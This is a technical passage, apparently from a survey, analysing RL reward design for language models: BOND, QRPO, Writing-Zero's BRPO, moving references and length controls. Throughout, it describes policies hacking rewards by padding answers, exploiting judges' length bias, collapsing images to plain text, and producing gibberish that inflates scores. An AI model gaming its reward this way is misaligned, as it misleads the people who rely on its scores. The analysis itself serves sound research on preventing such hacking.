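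For the detail term alone to offset a guaranteed loss, $1+F$ must grow by a factor of $e^{\mu/\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 0.1$ the factor is 2.7, so an answer with 10 supported claims would need about 29. With $\lambda = 0.01$ the factor is about 22,000, which no answer could reach.

The ablations fit this calculation. The policy trained on all three terms at $\lambda = 0.1$ produces 15 more supported claims than the one trained on only precision and the comparison, which adds about 0.041 to its reward. Its precision is 1.1 points lower and its win rate is 8.7 points lower, which together subtract about 0.020. The longer answers therefore receive a higher reward. At $\lambda = 0.01$, the extra claims would add only 0.004, and the shorter answers would receive a higher reward.

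The larger weight also makes riskier claims worthwhile. For an answer with that policy's average counts, a further claim raises the precision term only if it has at least a 71 per cent chance of being supported. The detail term lowers this threshold to 62 per cent. This may be why the answers contained 17.0 unsupported claims, compared with 10.8 when the reward had no detail term.

### A floor that the policy can pay to break

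Chen and colleagues train with Dr. GRPO, which doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so the weights in the reward keep their relative size in the advantages. They sample four answers per prompt. If all four beat the original model, each gets the same 0.1, which cancels out when the average is subtracted. If one loses, its advantage falls by 0.075 and each of the others rises by 0.025. The term therefore works as a floor on quality should, having no effect while every answer is good enough and discouraging the weaker ones once some are not.

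But the comparison is only a soft floor, because a policy can do worse on it and still earn a higher total reward through the other terms. This may be true even of the reward that gave the best win rate, which combined precision with the comparison. The policy trained on precision and detail had 6.4 points more precision than the one trained on that reward, but its win rate was 17.5 points lower. If the judge used in training agreed with GPT-4o, the extra precision would add 0.064 to the reward with the comparison, and the lost wins would subtract only 0.0175. The padded answers would therefore score higher unless $\mu$, the weight on the comparison, were above about 0.37.

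The run with the comparison didn't reach that policy, perhaps because a single pass over about 4,000 prompts was too short to find it, or because the training judge penalized padding more than GPT-4o did. A stricter design would reward precision and detail only when the answer wins the comparison. Losing would then lower the reward by far more than 0.1, but every mistake by the judge would also change it by that much.

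The small weight also explains why the comparison did little to improve the answers beyond the original model's level. Raising the win rate from 50 to 100 per cent would have added only 0.05 to the average reward, as much as a five-point gain in precision. The win-or-lose reward had not saturated, since that happens once the policy nearly always wins, and this policy won only about half the time.

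The same kind of comparison can improve a model when it is the whole reward. *Eat Your Precision* (Ryu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions and rewarded it only for answers that a judge preferred to the original model's. The judge, unlike the one at Meta, was told to consider factual correctness. It was also told to consider whether everything in the answer was necessary. The trained model won 65.4 per cent of its comparisons with the original. As in Writing-RL, a reference at the policy's starting level provided ample training signal.

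However, this kind of reward doesn't itself limit length. The answers in that experiment became 47 per cent longer. Some of the growth was probably useful, because the answers covered more of the required points and the share of necessary, correct content rose from 46.6 to 47.5 per cent. A judge that marks down padding can help limit length.

Still, the comparison kept answers far shorter than a reward with no measure of overall quality did. When Ryu and colleagues rewarded only coverage of a list of required points, answers became almost four times as long as the original model's and won just 3.1 per cent of comparisons. Their own method, which combines coverage with the share of sentences that are both necessary and correct, won 68.0 per cent. Its answers were about as long as those from training on the comparison alone, so directly penalising unnecessary content was at least as effective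 a guardrail as the comparison.

### Other ways to stop the padding

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds two separate terms to its factuality reward, a preference reward model's score for quality and a penalty for overlong answers.

Another option is to stop rewarding extra facts. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) first confirmed the problem in a different model, Qwen3-8B. Training it on a VeriScore reward lowered its AlpacaEval score from 54.7 to 42.2, and it gave more irrelevant facts and statements too general to be wrong. They then replaced VeriScore with a binary reward for the whole answer, which is 1 if a language model finds no contradiction with retrieved documents and 0 otherwise.

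Under this rule, a true but irrelevant fact can't make up for an error, and each additional claim makes an error more likely. If each claim independently has a 98 per cent chance of being right, an answer with 10 claims has no errors 82 per cent of the time, and one with 50 claims only 36 per cent. The model's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. Its AlpacaEval score was 53.9, almost as high as before training.

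The original model is again the guardrail, this time through the KL term. The easiest way to avoid errors is to say almost nothing, and in an ablation with a KL coefficient of 0.001, the policy gave very short, uninformative answers. Raising the coefficient to 0.003 prevented this. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10 per cent on any test of general ability, so the KL term may not be the only reason quality was preserved.

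## Moving the reference: best-of-N distillation

Writing-RL replaces reference answers one prompt at a time. A trainer can also replace the whole reference model, so that the policy is compared with stronger answers on every prompt at once. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024), from Google DeepMind, describes one such method.

Best-of-N sampling draws N answers from a model, scores them with a reward model and keeps the best one. It needs no training, but each answer it returns takes N times as much compute to produce. BOND, short for best-of-N distillation, builds on this by training a policy to give answers of the same quality in a single attempt.

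### From the best of N to a quantile reward

Let $\mu$ be the reference model, and let $q(y)$ be the probability that a random answer from $\mu$ scores no higher than $y$. An answer with $q = 0.9$ is at the 90th percentile of the reference model's answers. If ties are negligible, best-of-N sampling returns $y$ with probability

$$\pi_N(y) = N\,\mu(y)\,q(y)^{N-1} = N\,\mu(y)\,e^{(N-1)\log q(y)}$$

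because any of the N draws can produce $y$, and the other $N-1$ must all score no higher. In the toy problem, the best policy under a reward $w$ and a KL term of strength $\beta$ was $\mu(y)\,e^{w(y)/\beta}/Z$. The two formulas match if

$$w(y) = \log q(y), \qquad \beta = \frac{1}{N-1}$$

Imitating best-of-N is therefore the same as ordinary reinforcement learning with a KL term, where the reward is the logarithm of a response's quantile. N sets the strength of the KL term, which is 1/3 for N = 4 and 1/15 for N = 16. Since $q$ is a probability, it can't exceed 1, and the reward can't exceed $\log 1 = 0$. (Ties add a correction of at most $\log N/(N-1)$, which Sessa and colleagues found unimportant in practice.)

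The quantile is also the chance that an answer scores at least as high as a random answer from the reference model $\mu$, so this is a fixed-reference reward as long as $\mu$ stays the same. It depends only on how the reward model ranks answers, so a higher score doesn't increase the reward unless it also improves the answer's rank. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes the reward harder to hack. But if the reward model ranks long answers first, long answers still get the highest quantiles.

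### Small rewards near the top

The logarithm rewards a policy much more for avoiding bad answers than for finding outstanding ones. The table compares two improvements, and its last column assumes that the reward model's scores are normally distributed.

| Improvement | Gain in reward | Gain in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 50th to 90th percentile | 0.588 | 1.28 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | 0.009 | 0.76 |

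Moving from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile raises the score by more than half as much as moving from the median to the 90th, but earns only 1/65 of the reward. For N = 16, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the 90th-percentile answer over the median one by about 6,700, but those of the 99.9th-percentile answer over the 99th-percentile one by only 1.15.

In practice the quantile is also an estimate. Sessa and colleagues drew 16 answers per prompt from the reference model and counted how many scored no higher than the policy's answer, so the estimate moves in steps of 1/16. An answer that outscores all 16 gets the maximum reward of 0, which happens about 85 per cent of the time for a 99th-percentile answer and 98 per cent of the time for a 99.9th-percentile answer. Averaged over many draws, the estimated rewards for the two answers differ by about 0.009, but a single estimate for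 the 99th-percentile answer has a standard deviation of 0.026, nearly three times that difference.

Errors in estimating the quantile have a larger effect when N is large, because the target depends on the $(N-1)$th power of the quantile. With N = 16, estimating an answer's quantile as 15/16 instead of 1 cuts its target probability by 62 per cent.

### The summarisation experiment

BOND combines supervised learning on best-of-N answers sampled from the reference model with a policy gradient on the policy's own answers. The policy gradient uses $\log q$, which the reference model determines, as the reward and includes the KL term. Its baseline is the average return of the other responses in the batch, which only reduces noise.

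Sessa and colleagues tested this on XSum, a summarisation dataset, with a T5 language model as the policy. Their reward model estimated whether a summary follows from the article. They kept the reference fixed and trained with N = 4, 8 and 16. Both the average score and the average log quantile stopped rising early, and earlier for smaller N.

The training target partly explains the plateau. For best-of-N answers, the average of $\log q$ is exactly $-1/N$, which is −0.25, −0.125 and −0.0625 for N = 4, 8 and 16. A policy that reaches this level has learned what it was trained to do. Moving to a higher quantile would add more KL penalty than reward.

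The iterative version kept N at 2 or 4 and replaced the reference model with the current policy every 1,000 steps. The score and the log quantile kept rising throughout the run, faster with N = 4 than with N = 2.

This works because the best of two best-of-two answers is the best of four. After M rounds with N = 2, the target is the best of $2^M$ answers from the original model. Each replacement also restores the differences in reward. An answer at quantile $q$ of the original model is at quantile $q^N$ among best-of-N answers, because the best of N draws scores no higher than that answer only if all N draws do. The table applies this to a reference model after six rounds of best-of-two, which is equivalent to best-of-64.

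| | Against the original model | Against the best-of-64 model |
|---|---|---|
| Quantile of the 99th-percentile answer | 0.990 | 0.526 |
| Quantile of the 99.9th-percentile answer | 0.999 | 0.938 |
| Difference in reward | 0.009 | 0.579 |

Against the stronger reference, the two answers differ in reward by almost as much as the 50th and 90th percentiles did at the start. Sixteen samples are now enough to tell them apart, because one answer beats about 8 of the samples and the other about 15.

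Replacing the reference didn't improve the trade-off between reward and distance from the original model. When Sessa and colleagues plotted the log quantile against the KL divergence from that model, the iterative and fixed runs followed essentially the same curve. The iterative runs went further along it, and the trainer didn't have to choose a large N in advance.

### The practical version

Sampling 16 reference answers for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so Sessa and colleagues developed J-BOND, which needs two answers from the reference model and one from the policy. The supervised part trains the policy on the better of the two reference answers. The reinforcement learning part gives the policy's answer a reward of $-\log 16$, about −2.77, if that answer scores below both reference answers, and 0 otherwise.

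The number comes from matching the two rewards at the median. A median answer scores below both reference answers a quarter of the time, so its average reward is $-2.77/4 = -0.69$, which equals $\log 0.5$. For an answer at quantile $q$, the average is

$$-\log(16)\,(1-q)^2$$

J-BOND's expected reward flattens sooner than the logarithm. Moving from the 50th to the 90th percentile raises it by 0.67, about 2,400 times the gain from moving from the 99th to the 99.9th. For the logarithm, the ratio is 65. J-BOND therefore depends more on a reference that keeps improving.

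After each update, the algorithm sets the reference model's parameters to a weighted average, with 98 per cent of the weight on their old values and 2 per cent on the policy's. On the 7-billion-parameter Gemma model, Sessa and colleagues compared this with copying the policy into the reference every 50 steps. The reward rose equally fast with both methods, but the policy with the averaged reference stayed much closer to the original model. With the 2-billion-parameter model, a faster-moving average made the reward rise faster, and an additional KL penalty towards the moving reference slowed the policy's drift and improved the trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

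*BOND: Aligning LLMs with Best-of-N Distillation* also compares J-BOND with REINFORCE at four strengths of the ordinary KL term, from 0.001 to 1. J-BOND reached a higher reward at a given KL divergence than REINFORCE did at any of the four strengths. Its reward kept improving while its distance from the original model grew steadily. The rewards come from the same reward model that the policy trained on, so they can't show whether the answers themselves kept getting better.

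Google used J-BOND to train several released models, including Gemma 1.1. The 7-billion-parameter version outperformed Mistral 7B v0.2 Instruct in safety and instruction following, but the two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of J-BOND.

### What a fixed reference prevents

Best-of-N sampling from a fixed model can make any response at most N times as likely, because $q(y)^{N-1}$ is never more than 1. This limits how much the policy can exploit a mistake by the reward model. If the fixed model gives a nonsensical answer once in a million attempts, and the reward model ranks that answer above everything else, the best-of-16 policy gives it about 16 times in a million, which is still rare.

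With best-of-two and a moving reference, the limit doubles each time the reference is replaced. After 10 rounds, the nonsensical answer appears about once in a thousand attempts. After 20 rounds, the target is the best of about a million answers, and the nonsensical answer appears 65 per cent of the time. Sessa and colleagues warn that too large an N eventually over-optimises the reward. Iteration removes the need to choose N, but the trainer then has to decide when to stop.

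Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation*, make a more general argument about such updates. They work on diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. Suppose that each round of training reaches the optimum for a reward $r$ and a KL term towards the current reference, and that the result becomes the next reference. Each round then multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales them, so after K rounds

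$$\pi_K(y) \propto \mu(y)\,e^{K\,r(y)/\beta}$$

K rounds produce the same policy as a single round with a KL term K times weaker. As K grows, the policy concentrates on the highest-reward responses, and the original model's probabilities matter less. With $\beta = 0.5$, if one response scores a point above another, each round multiplies the first one's probability relative to the second by 7.4, and seven rounds multiply it by 1.2 million.

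The formula assumes a fixed reward function. In BOND, the quantiles change with every new reference, so the pressure grows faster. Ten rounds of best-of-two are equivalent to a KL term 1,023 times weaker than the first round's, but the formula gives a factor of ten. Something similar may happen in Zhu and colleagues' own training because it divides by each group's standard deviation, as GRPO does, which enlarges small differences.

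J-BOND averages the parameters, which doesn't follow the formula exactly. Zhu and colleagues argue that averaging slows the accumulation but doesn't stop it unless a further term keeps the policy close to the original model.

### Tying the policy to the original model

Zhu and colleagues tested how fast the reference should move, using the image model Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a reward for legible text. With a fast-moving reference, the reward rose sooner, but the distance from the original model became large and unstable. The images collapsed to plain text on flat backgrounds, which met the reward for legible text but left out the rest of the prompt.

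Centered Reward Distillation uses a slower-moving reference and adds a second KL penalty towards the original model. This penalty gets stronger as an image's reward rises, so low-reward images can change quickly while high-reward images, where hacking is more likely, stay closer to the original model's output.

The table compares the result with DiffusionNFT, an earlier method with a moving reference. ImageReward is a learned estimate of how much people like an image, measured here on a separate set of prompts.

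| Model | Text accuracy | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.97 | −0.81 |
| Centered Reward Distillation | 0.92 | 0.87 |

DiffusionNFT gained five more points of text accuracy but produced much worse images, even though Zhu and colleagues used an early checkpoint, before reward hacking became severe. The two methods also differ in other ways. A more direct test added the new KL penalty to DiffusionNFT, with a different reward, for placing the right objects in a picture. The penalty preserved image quality while the reward stayed high. However, keeping the model closer to the original makes the reward rise more slowly.

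BOND uses its moving reference both to supply the answers that the policy has to beat and as the model that the KL term pulls the policy towards. A trainer can instead change the opponents and keep the KL reference fixed, as in the self-play method of Munos and colleagues. If the reward is a win probability between 0 and 1, training can then multiply the odds of one response over another by at most $e^{1/\beta}$, however often the opponents change. For $\beta = 0.1$ this limit is about 22,000. A very weak KL term, like the one in Writing-RL, sets no useful limit.

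In *Faster WIND*, Yang and colleagues prove a related result about iterated best-of-N. If each round starts from the previous round's result, the process converges to a policy that gives only the highest-scoring responses. If each round also mixes in the original model with a fixed weight, it converges to an equilibrium of a game with a KL term, so the original model continues to influence the policy.

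They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for three rounds with each of three methods. GPT-4 graded the resulting models out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WIND, their own method | 7.99 | 8.06 | 8.20 |
| SPPO, a self-play method | 8.03 | 7.94 | 7.91 |
| A variant of J-BOND | 7.86 | 7.85 | 7.78 |

The results are consistent with the argument for keeping a KL term towards the original model, since WIND has one and SPPO does not. But the differences in results are small, and the methods also differ in their losses and sampling.

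### Resetting the reference or weakening the penalty

A trainer who wants the policy to move further could either reset the reference several times or weaken the KL term from the start. Both lead to the same optimum under Zhu and colleagues' formula, but *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) finds that resetting works better in practice.

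It also compares resets with a schedule that keeps the original reference and divides $\beta$ by 2, 3, 4 and so on in successive rounds. If the earlier rounds converged, each round has the same optimum under this schedule as it would after a reset. The paper attributes the resets' advantage to the KL term. After a reset, this term keeps the policy near a region found to be good in the previous round, whereas a weaker penalty towards the original model lets the policy move away from that model in any direction.

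The interval between resets also matters. For a 1-billion-parameter model trained on summarisation for 1,500 steps in total, more steps between resets gave a better trade-off between KL divergence and gold reward. Gold reward is the score from a separate evaluator that stands in for true quality, so it is better evidence of improvement than a rise in the training reward. These results don't contradict the warning about hacking, because they compare resets with an equally weak penalty. After enough resets, the penalty still fails to keep the policy close to the original model.

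### Quantile rewards with a fixed reference

A quantile reward doesn't require a moving reference. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses the quantile as the reward, without the logarithm, and measures it against the model that training starts from. The method, QRPO, learns from a fixed collection of answers, so the policy doesn't have to generate new ones during training.

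Their reason for using quantiles is mathematical. The constant $Z$ in the formula for the optimal policy is usually unknown because it is a sum over every possible response. By their estimate, if rewards followed a standard normal distribution and $\beta$ were 0.1, a usable estimate of $Z$ would take about $10^{40}$ samples. The quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the reward model's scale, so

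$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

With $Z$ known, each answer has a definite target probability, and QRPO trains the policy to match it. For $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,200. The target for the top answer is then 10 times its probability under the original model, and the target for a median answer is about a fifteenth of its original probability. Matrenok and colleagues point out that QRPO's optimum approximates best-of-N with $N = 1/\beta + 1$, which is 11 here.

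The experiments measured the quantiles with 1 to 20 reference answers per prompt. When the training answers came from the original model, more reference answers steadily improved the result. When they came from a stronger model, one or three reference answers were enough, because most of the stronger model's answers lie beyond the reference model's usual range, where using 20 samples doesn't distinguish them much better than using one.

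With a single reference answer, the quantile is either 0 or 1, which is the win-or-lose reward described earlier. Matrenok and colleagues used this setting for their best models on Magpie-Air, a dataset of answers from a stronger model. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama model initially won 18.1 per cent of comparisons on AlpacaEval after length correction. QRPO raised this to 50.6 per cent and Direct Preference Optimization to 47.7 per cent. Supervised training on the preferred answers raised it to only 23.0 per cent, so QRPO's gain can't come merely from copying a better model. With the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, QRPO did about as well as the best competing methods.

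In early tests, taking the logarithm of the quantile, as BOND does, made QRPO slightly worse. Reproducing best-of-N exactly requires the logarithm, but a trainer who only wants better answers may not need it.

Matrenok and colleagues also report less length bias with QRPO. For the Llama model trained on Magpie-Air, they compared the length of each answer with how much training had raised its probability. The two were clearly correlated after Direct Preference Optimization, but not after QRPO. Their reward model was designed to counteract length bias, and they suggest that turning its scores into simple preferences discards this correction. The quantile is probably not the reason QRPO avoids the bias, because REBEL, which learns from differences between scores, showed no correlation either.

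The other results are less reassuring about length. On UltraFeedback, a second dataset, the QRPO-trained Llama model won 65.6 per cent of AlpacaEval comparisons without length correction and 49.8 per cent with it. This gap suggests that its answers were long. For Direct Preference Optimization on the same data, the correction raised the win rate from 34.3 to 39.4 per cent.

QRPO's reference stayed fixed throughout these experiments, so they show that a fixed reference can work well, but not for how long. Matrenok and colleagues suggest using QRPO in pipelines that update the reference between rounds, as the developers of Llama 3 did with Direct Preference Optimization.

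### A moving reference inside a token reward

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, compare a fixed and a moving reference directly, but their reference supplies probabilities instead of rival answers. They train a second language model, $\pi_\phi$, to recognise whether a partly written solution is likely to end in a correct answer. For each plausible next token, part of the advantage is

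$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(\text{token})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{token})}$$

A token therefore becomes more likely if $\pi_\phi$ gives it a higher probability than the reference does. The reference is either the model from before reinforcement learning or the policy that generated the current batch. The table shows average accuracy over five mathematics tests.

| Model | Fixed original model | Current policy |
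|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15.2% | 16.7% |
| Llama3.2-1B | 3.8% | 4.8% |

Gao and colleagues attribute the difference to noise. As the policy moves away from the original model, some tokens become much more or less likely, and correcting for this mismatch makes the estimates unstable. The gains are modest, and the comparison doesn't include repeated training runs.

The formula suggests another reason. Once the policy gives a token the same probability as $\pi_\phi$ does, the advantage measured against the current policy is zero, so the pressure on that token stops. Measured against the original model, the token would still have a positive advantage, even though the policy had already learned it. The moving reference therefore removes pressure here, whereas in BOND each new reference renews it.

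The setting also limits reward hacking. A program checks the final answers, and its verdicts are used both in the reward and as labels for continually retraining $\pi_\phi$ on the policy's latest solutions. But when Gao and colleagues retrained the reward model without balancing right and wrong answers, its accuracy fell to about chance and the policy did worse than with a frozen reward model. In creative writing, where no program can check the output, they expect a trainer would have to use a frozen reward model or pay for human feedback.

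## A sibling response as the reference: Writing-Zero

BOND's reference model lags behind the policy. A trainer can remove this lag by comparing each response with another that the policy has just written. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Writing-Zero* to train a model for Chinese creative writing, and they call the method Bootstrapped Relative Policy Optimization (BRPO).

### How BRPO works

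For each prompt, BRPO takes five steps:

1. The policy writes a group of 16 texts.
2. The trainer picks one of them at random as the reference.
3. A judge compares the texts in the group with the reference and gives both texts in each pair a score between 0 and 10.
4. A text that scores higher than the reference gets +1, and any other text gets −1. If the judge votes more than once, the text has to win every vote.
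5. The trainer adds up the 16 results and drops the prompt if the sum is above 9.6 or below −9.6.

BRPO uses the +1 or −1 directly as the advantage, without subtracting the group's mean or dividing by its standard deviation. The last step resembles DAPO's removal of groups that give no learning signal, but it also drops groups whose rewards are mostly +1 or mostly −1. Jia and colleagues do this to avoid learning from a reference that is unusually good or bad, or that has some superficial feature to which the judge overreacts.

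With a single reference, BRPO needs only 15 comparisons for a group of 16, whereas comparing every pair would take 120. The reward is coarser, though, since a text that barely beats the reference gets the same +1 as the best text in the group. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, keeps the single reference but replaces the win or loss with a graded score. The judge rates the difference between two texts from −2 to 2 on several criteria, and the reward is the weighted average of these ratings.

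Jia and colleagues first considered using the best text from an earlier round as the reference, but rejected this because the policy improves quickly and the old text soon becomes too easy to beat. This is the saturation problem that Writing-RL's ladder of references was meant to solve. They also argue that their judge only compares pairs, so finding the best text would require a second model to score texts individually. This argument is weaker because a knockout tournament finds a winner among 16 texts in 15 comparisons, as many as BRPO already makes. They give no results for the rejected version.

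### Do the advantages average zero?

Jia and colleagues write that BRPO's advantages have an expectation of zero and therefore need no normalisation. By their own formula, this is slightly off. Suppose the judge ranks the texts consistently, with no ties, and let $W$ be the number of texts that beat the reference. The sum of the advantages is

$$W - (16 - W) = 2W - 16$$

Because the trainer picks the reference at random, $W$ is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 15. Its average is 7.5, so the sum averages −1. The wins and losses of the other 15 texts cancel out on average, but the reference always gets −1 because it can't score higher than itself and *Writing-Zero* makes no exception for it.

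Ties also count as −1. If a tenth of the comparisons were ties, the average sum would be −2.5. Ties should be rare because the judge gives scores with decimals, but the voting rule also lowers the sum. If two votes disagreed in a fifth of the comparisons, the average sum would be −4. Jia and colleagues do not say whether a text with inconsistent votes should get 0 instead, which would bring the average back to −1.

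The filter happens to correct the offset. It keeps a group only if $W$ is between 4 and 12, and the average of those values is 8, which gives an average sum of 0. So the claim holds for the groups BRPO trains on, provided the judge is consistent and there are no ties. With a less consistent judge, lopsided groups are rarer, so the filter removes fewer of them and the average sum is between −1 and 0.

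An offset of −1 is only about −0.06 per text, and it hardly matters. Without the filter, it has no effect on the average update, because the reference is a random sample and the effects of lowering the probability of random samples cancel out over many groups. The sums for individual groups are much further from zero than the average. The sum for a group that passes the filter can be anywhere from −8 to 8, or up to half a point per text in either direction. GRPO would remove this variation by subtracting the group mean.

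The offset could matter slightly if BRPO keeps GRPO's division of the loss by response length. Shifting all rewards down then favours longer responses, as Schwab's formula for length-normalised updates shows. The effect would be tiny at −0.06 per text, but a strict voting rule would make it larger.

Other methods avoid the problem. *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), which trains a storytelling model, also picks a random sibling as the reference but gives it a reward of 0. *UniCreative* (Wei, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) draws a separate random sibling for each text, never the text itself, and then applies GRPO's usual normalisation.

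The filter has a larger effect on how BRPO distributes credit. With a consistent judge and no filter, the best of 16 texts gets an average advantage of +0.88 and the fourth best gets +0.50. The filter drops every group whose reference is among the best four, so in the remaining groups the best four texts all get +1, no matter how far they stand out. Under GRPO, a single text that scores far above 15 equal siblings gets an advantage of +3.87. If that high score comes from a flaw in the reward model, GRPO reinforces the flaw much more strongly than BRPO does.

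### Results

Jia and colleagues trained two models with BRPO. Writing-Zero started from Qwen3-32B-Base, a 32-billion-parameter model with no fine-tuning on writing examples. Writing-R1 started from an in-house model that had already undergone supervised fine-tuning. For comparison, they also trained both starting models using GRPO and a scalar reward model, which scores one text at a time.

The table includes two writing tests. WritingBench, the public benchmark that Writing-RL also used, is scored out of 10. The in-house test has 211 prompts. Its answers are scored by a separate reward model trained on human preferences for those prompts. Self-justification is text in which the model explains how well its answer meets the request. *Writing-Zero* gives no unit for the lengths.

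| Model | Mean length | Self-justification | WritingBench | In-house test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | not reported | not reported | 6.89 | 1.23 |
| Base, scalar reward and GRPO | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Base, BRPO (Writing-Zero) | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |
| Supervised model | 1,251 | 125 | 8.56 | 3.31 |
| Supervised, scalar reward and GRPO | not reported | not reported | 8.77 | 3.69 |
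| Supervised, BRPO (Writing-R1) | not reported | not reported | 8.68 | 3.93 |

Writing-Zero's answers are 580 units shorter than the scalar-reward model's, and self-justification accounts for 359 of those units. Without self-justification, the scalar-reward model's answers are 1,455 units long, Writing-Zero's are 1,234 and the supervised model's are 1,126. Writing-Zero's answers are then about 10 per cent longer than the supervised model's, although the two models' total lengths are almost equal.

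The scalar-reward run from the base model is a poor comparison because its training went badly wrong. Jia and colleagues report that its answers became largely unreadable gibberish and that reward hacking probably inflated its WritingBench score of 8.87. The runs that started from the supervised model make a fairer comparison, but *Writing-Zero* doesn't give their lengths. In those runs, BRPO scores 0.24 points higher than the scalar reward on the in-house test and 0.09 lower on WritingBench.

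In a human comparison on 166 prompts, Writing-R1 was better than the supervised model on 47, equal on 106 and worse on 13, a clear improvement. It was better than the scalar-reward version on 28, equal on 120 and worse on 18. If those two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 28 to 18 would occur almost one time in five, so this result doesn't settle whether BRPO did better than GRPO with a scalar reward.

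### The judge changed too

The two kinds of training used different judges as well as different baselines. BRPO's judge was a fine-tuned copy of Qwen3-32B-Base that writes criteria for the prompt and a critique of both texts before scoring them. It is instructed to give a lower relevance score to an answer with unnecessary information, which could explain the drop in self-justification regardless of what the judge compares the text with.

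On pairs of creative texts, the new judge agreed with human preferences 57.5 per cent of the time, compared with 64.7 per cent for the scalar reward model, which had far more training data. Jia and colleagues had to stop training the judge early because over 95 per cent of its groups were all right or all wrong and gave no signal. A less accurate judge can still be safer to train against if its mistakes are harder to exploit, or if BRPO limits the reward from each mistake.

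Taking eight votes instead of one raised the judge's accuracy only to 59.2 per cent. If its errors were independent across votes, the majority would have been right about 66 per cent of the time. Most of the errors must therefore recur, and a policy can learn to exploit recurring errors. With two votes per comparison, the trained model's in-house score rose from 3.84 to 3.86.

The sample answers also suggest that neither change removed the habit completely. When asked for a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, the scalar-reward version of the supervised model wrote four cards and a list of design notes. Writing-R1 wrote one card but still added five points about its design. It also explained its photo caption, though it added no comment to a message for a heartbroken friend. The supervised model already had this habit, so Writing-Zero's lower figure of 58 may partly come from starting without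 supervised examples.

Two more training runs would help separate the causes. One would keep the scalar reward model but use BRPO's rewards, giving a text +1 if it scores higher than a random sibling and −1 otherwise. If its answers were still long and full of self-justification, BRPO's comparison wouldn't be what prevents such answers. The other would keep the pairwise judge but compare each text with a fixed one, such as the supervised model's answer. If its answers stayed as short as Writing-Zero's, the sibling reference wouldn't be necessary. All the runs should use the same filter and starting model.

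*RRC* comes close to this design. It trained a scalar reward model and a generative judge on the same preference data, starting from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The judge was much better at picking the preferred response in a pair. But most of this advantage disappeared in reinforcement learning when the reward was the judge's probability that a response beat the policy's most likely answer. *RRC* then used rankings as the reward, counting a response's wins over either its siblings or a few reference answers. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 35.8 per cent with probability-based rewards to 41.3 per cent. So how a comparison is turned into a reward can make a substantial difference, though these scores don't show how it affects response length.

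### Why siblings don't remove a preference for length

Before filtering, BRPO's average update points in the same direction as the self-play update in the toy problem, where the average win rate is always one half. If the judge favours longer texts, the update pushes the policy toward longer texts. For example, if the judge always picks the longer of two texts, the four longest texts in each group that passes BRPO's filter get +1 and the four shortest get −1, whether the group averages 1,000 tokens or 10,000. Nothing in BRPO opposes this growth in length, so the short answers in *Writing-Zero* must depend on a judge with little preference for length, or on training that stopped before the preference had much effect.

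*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports such growth in an experiment on summarising news articles. The policy, Qwen3-8B, writes four answers to each prompt and judges them itself. It compares every pair four times, with the order reversed in half of the comparisons, and an answer's reward is its share of wins. Although the judge is instructed not to let length influence its verdict, the average summary grew past 1,000 tokens within a few iterations. When Ou and colleagues added a length control, the average stayed around 600.

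Part of this growth may come from training the judge together with the policy. Ou and colleagues reward a verdict if it agrees with the overall ranking of the four answers. A judge that always picked the longer answer would agree with its own ranking every time, so this reward can strengthen an existing preference for length.

### Comparing only texts of similar length

*SERL* controls length by changing how it compares responses. A win counts only if the winner's length is between 80 and 120 per cent of the loser's, and it scores the loser's length divided by the winner's. If a 1,100-token answer beats a 1,000-token one, it scores 0.91, while the shorter answer would have scored 1.1 if it had won. If the longer answer had 1,300 tokens instead, neither answer could gain anything from the comparison.

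For an answer that is 10 per cent longer, the control offsets the judge's bias if the longer answer wins no more than about 55 per cent of the time. The judge in the toy problem picks a 1,100-token answer over a 1,000-token one in 62 per cent of comparisons, so it would still push length up. Its bias depends on the number of extra tokens, while the control depends on the ratio of the lengths. For small differences in length, the control is therefore stronger when answers are shorter than about 400 tokens, and the bias is stronger when they are longer. Like the group-relative penalties for reasoning models, this control sets no fixed ceiling on length.

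The 20 per cent limit also discourages answers of unusual length. In a group of 500, 550, 600 and 1,000 tokens, the longest answer can't win any comparison that counts, so it gets a reward of 0 even if it is by far the best. The same applies to a very short answer, so the limit slows changes in length, including useful ones.

By the end of training, *SERL*'s summaries were 12 per cent longer than the original model's and its stories 21 per cent longer, although the prompt asked for stories of about 200 words. Longer answers can't explain the improvement on general questions, because those answers became 3 per cent shorter while the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 52.4 to 59.9 per cent.

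### Fixed limits alongside the comparison

*UniCreative* keeps the comparison unchanged and adds separate length penalties. A text gets +2 if the judge prefers it to a random sibling and −2 otherwise. It then loses points if it exceeds a maximum length on a short task, such as writing a greeting, or falls below a minimum length on a long-form task. Wei and colleagues argue that pairwise comparison reduces scalar reward models' preference for wordy answers. But they added the penalties because, they report, policies tended to write too much on short tasks and too little on long ones.

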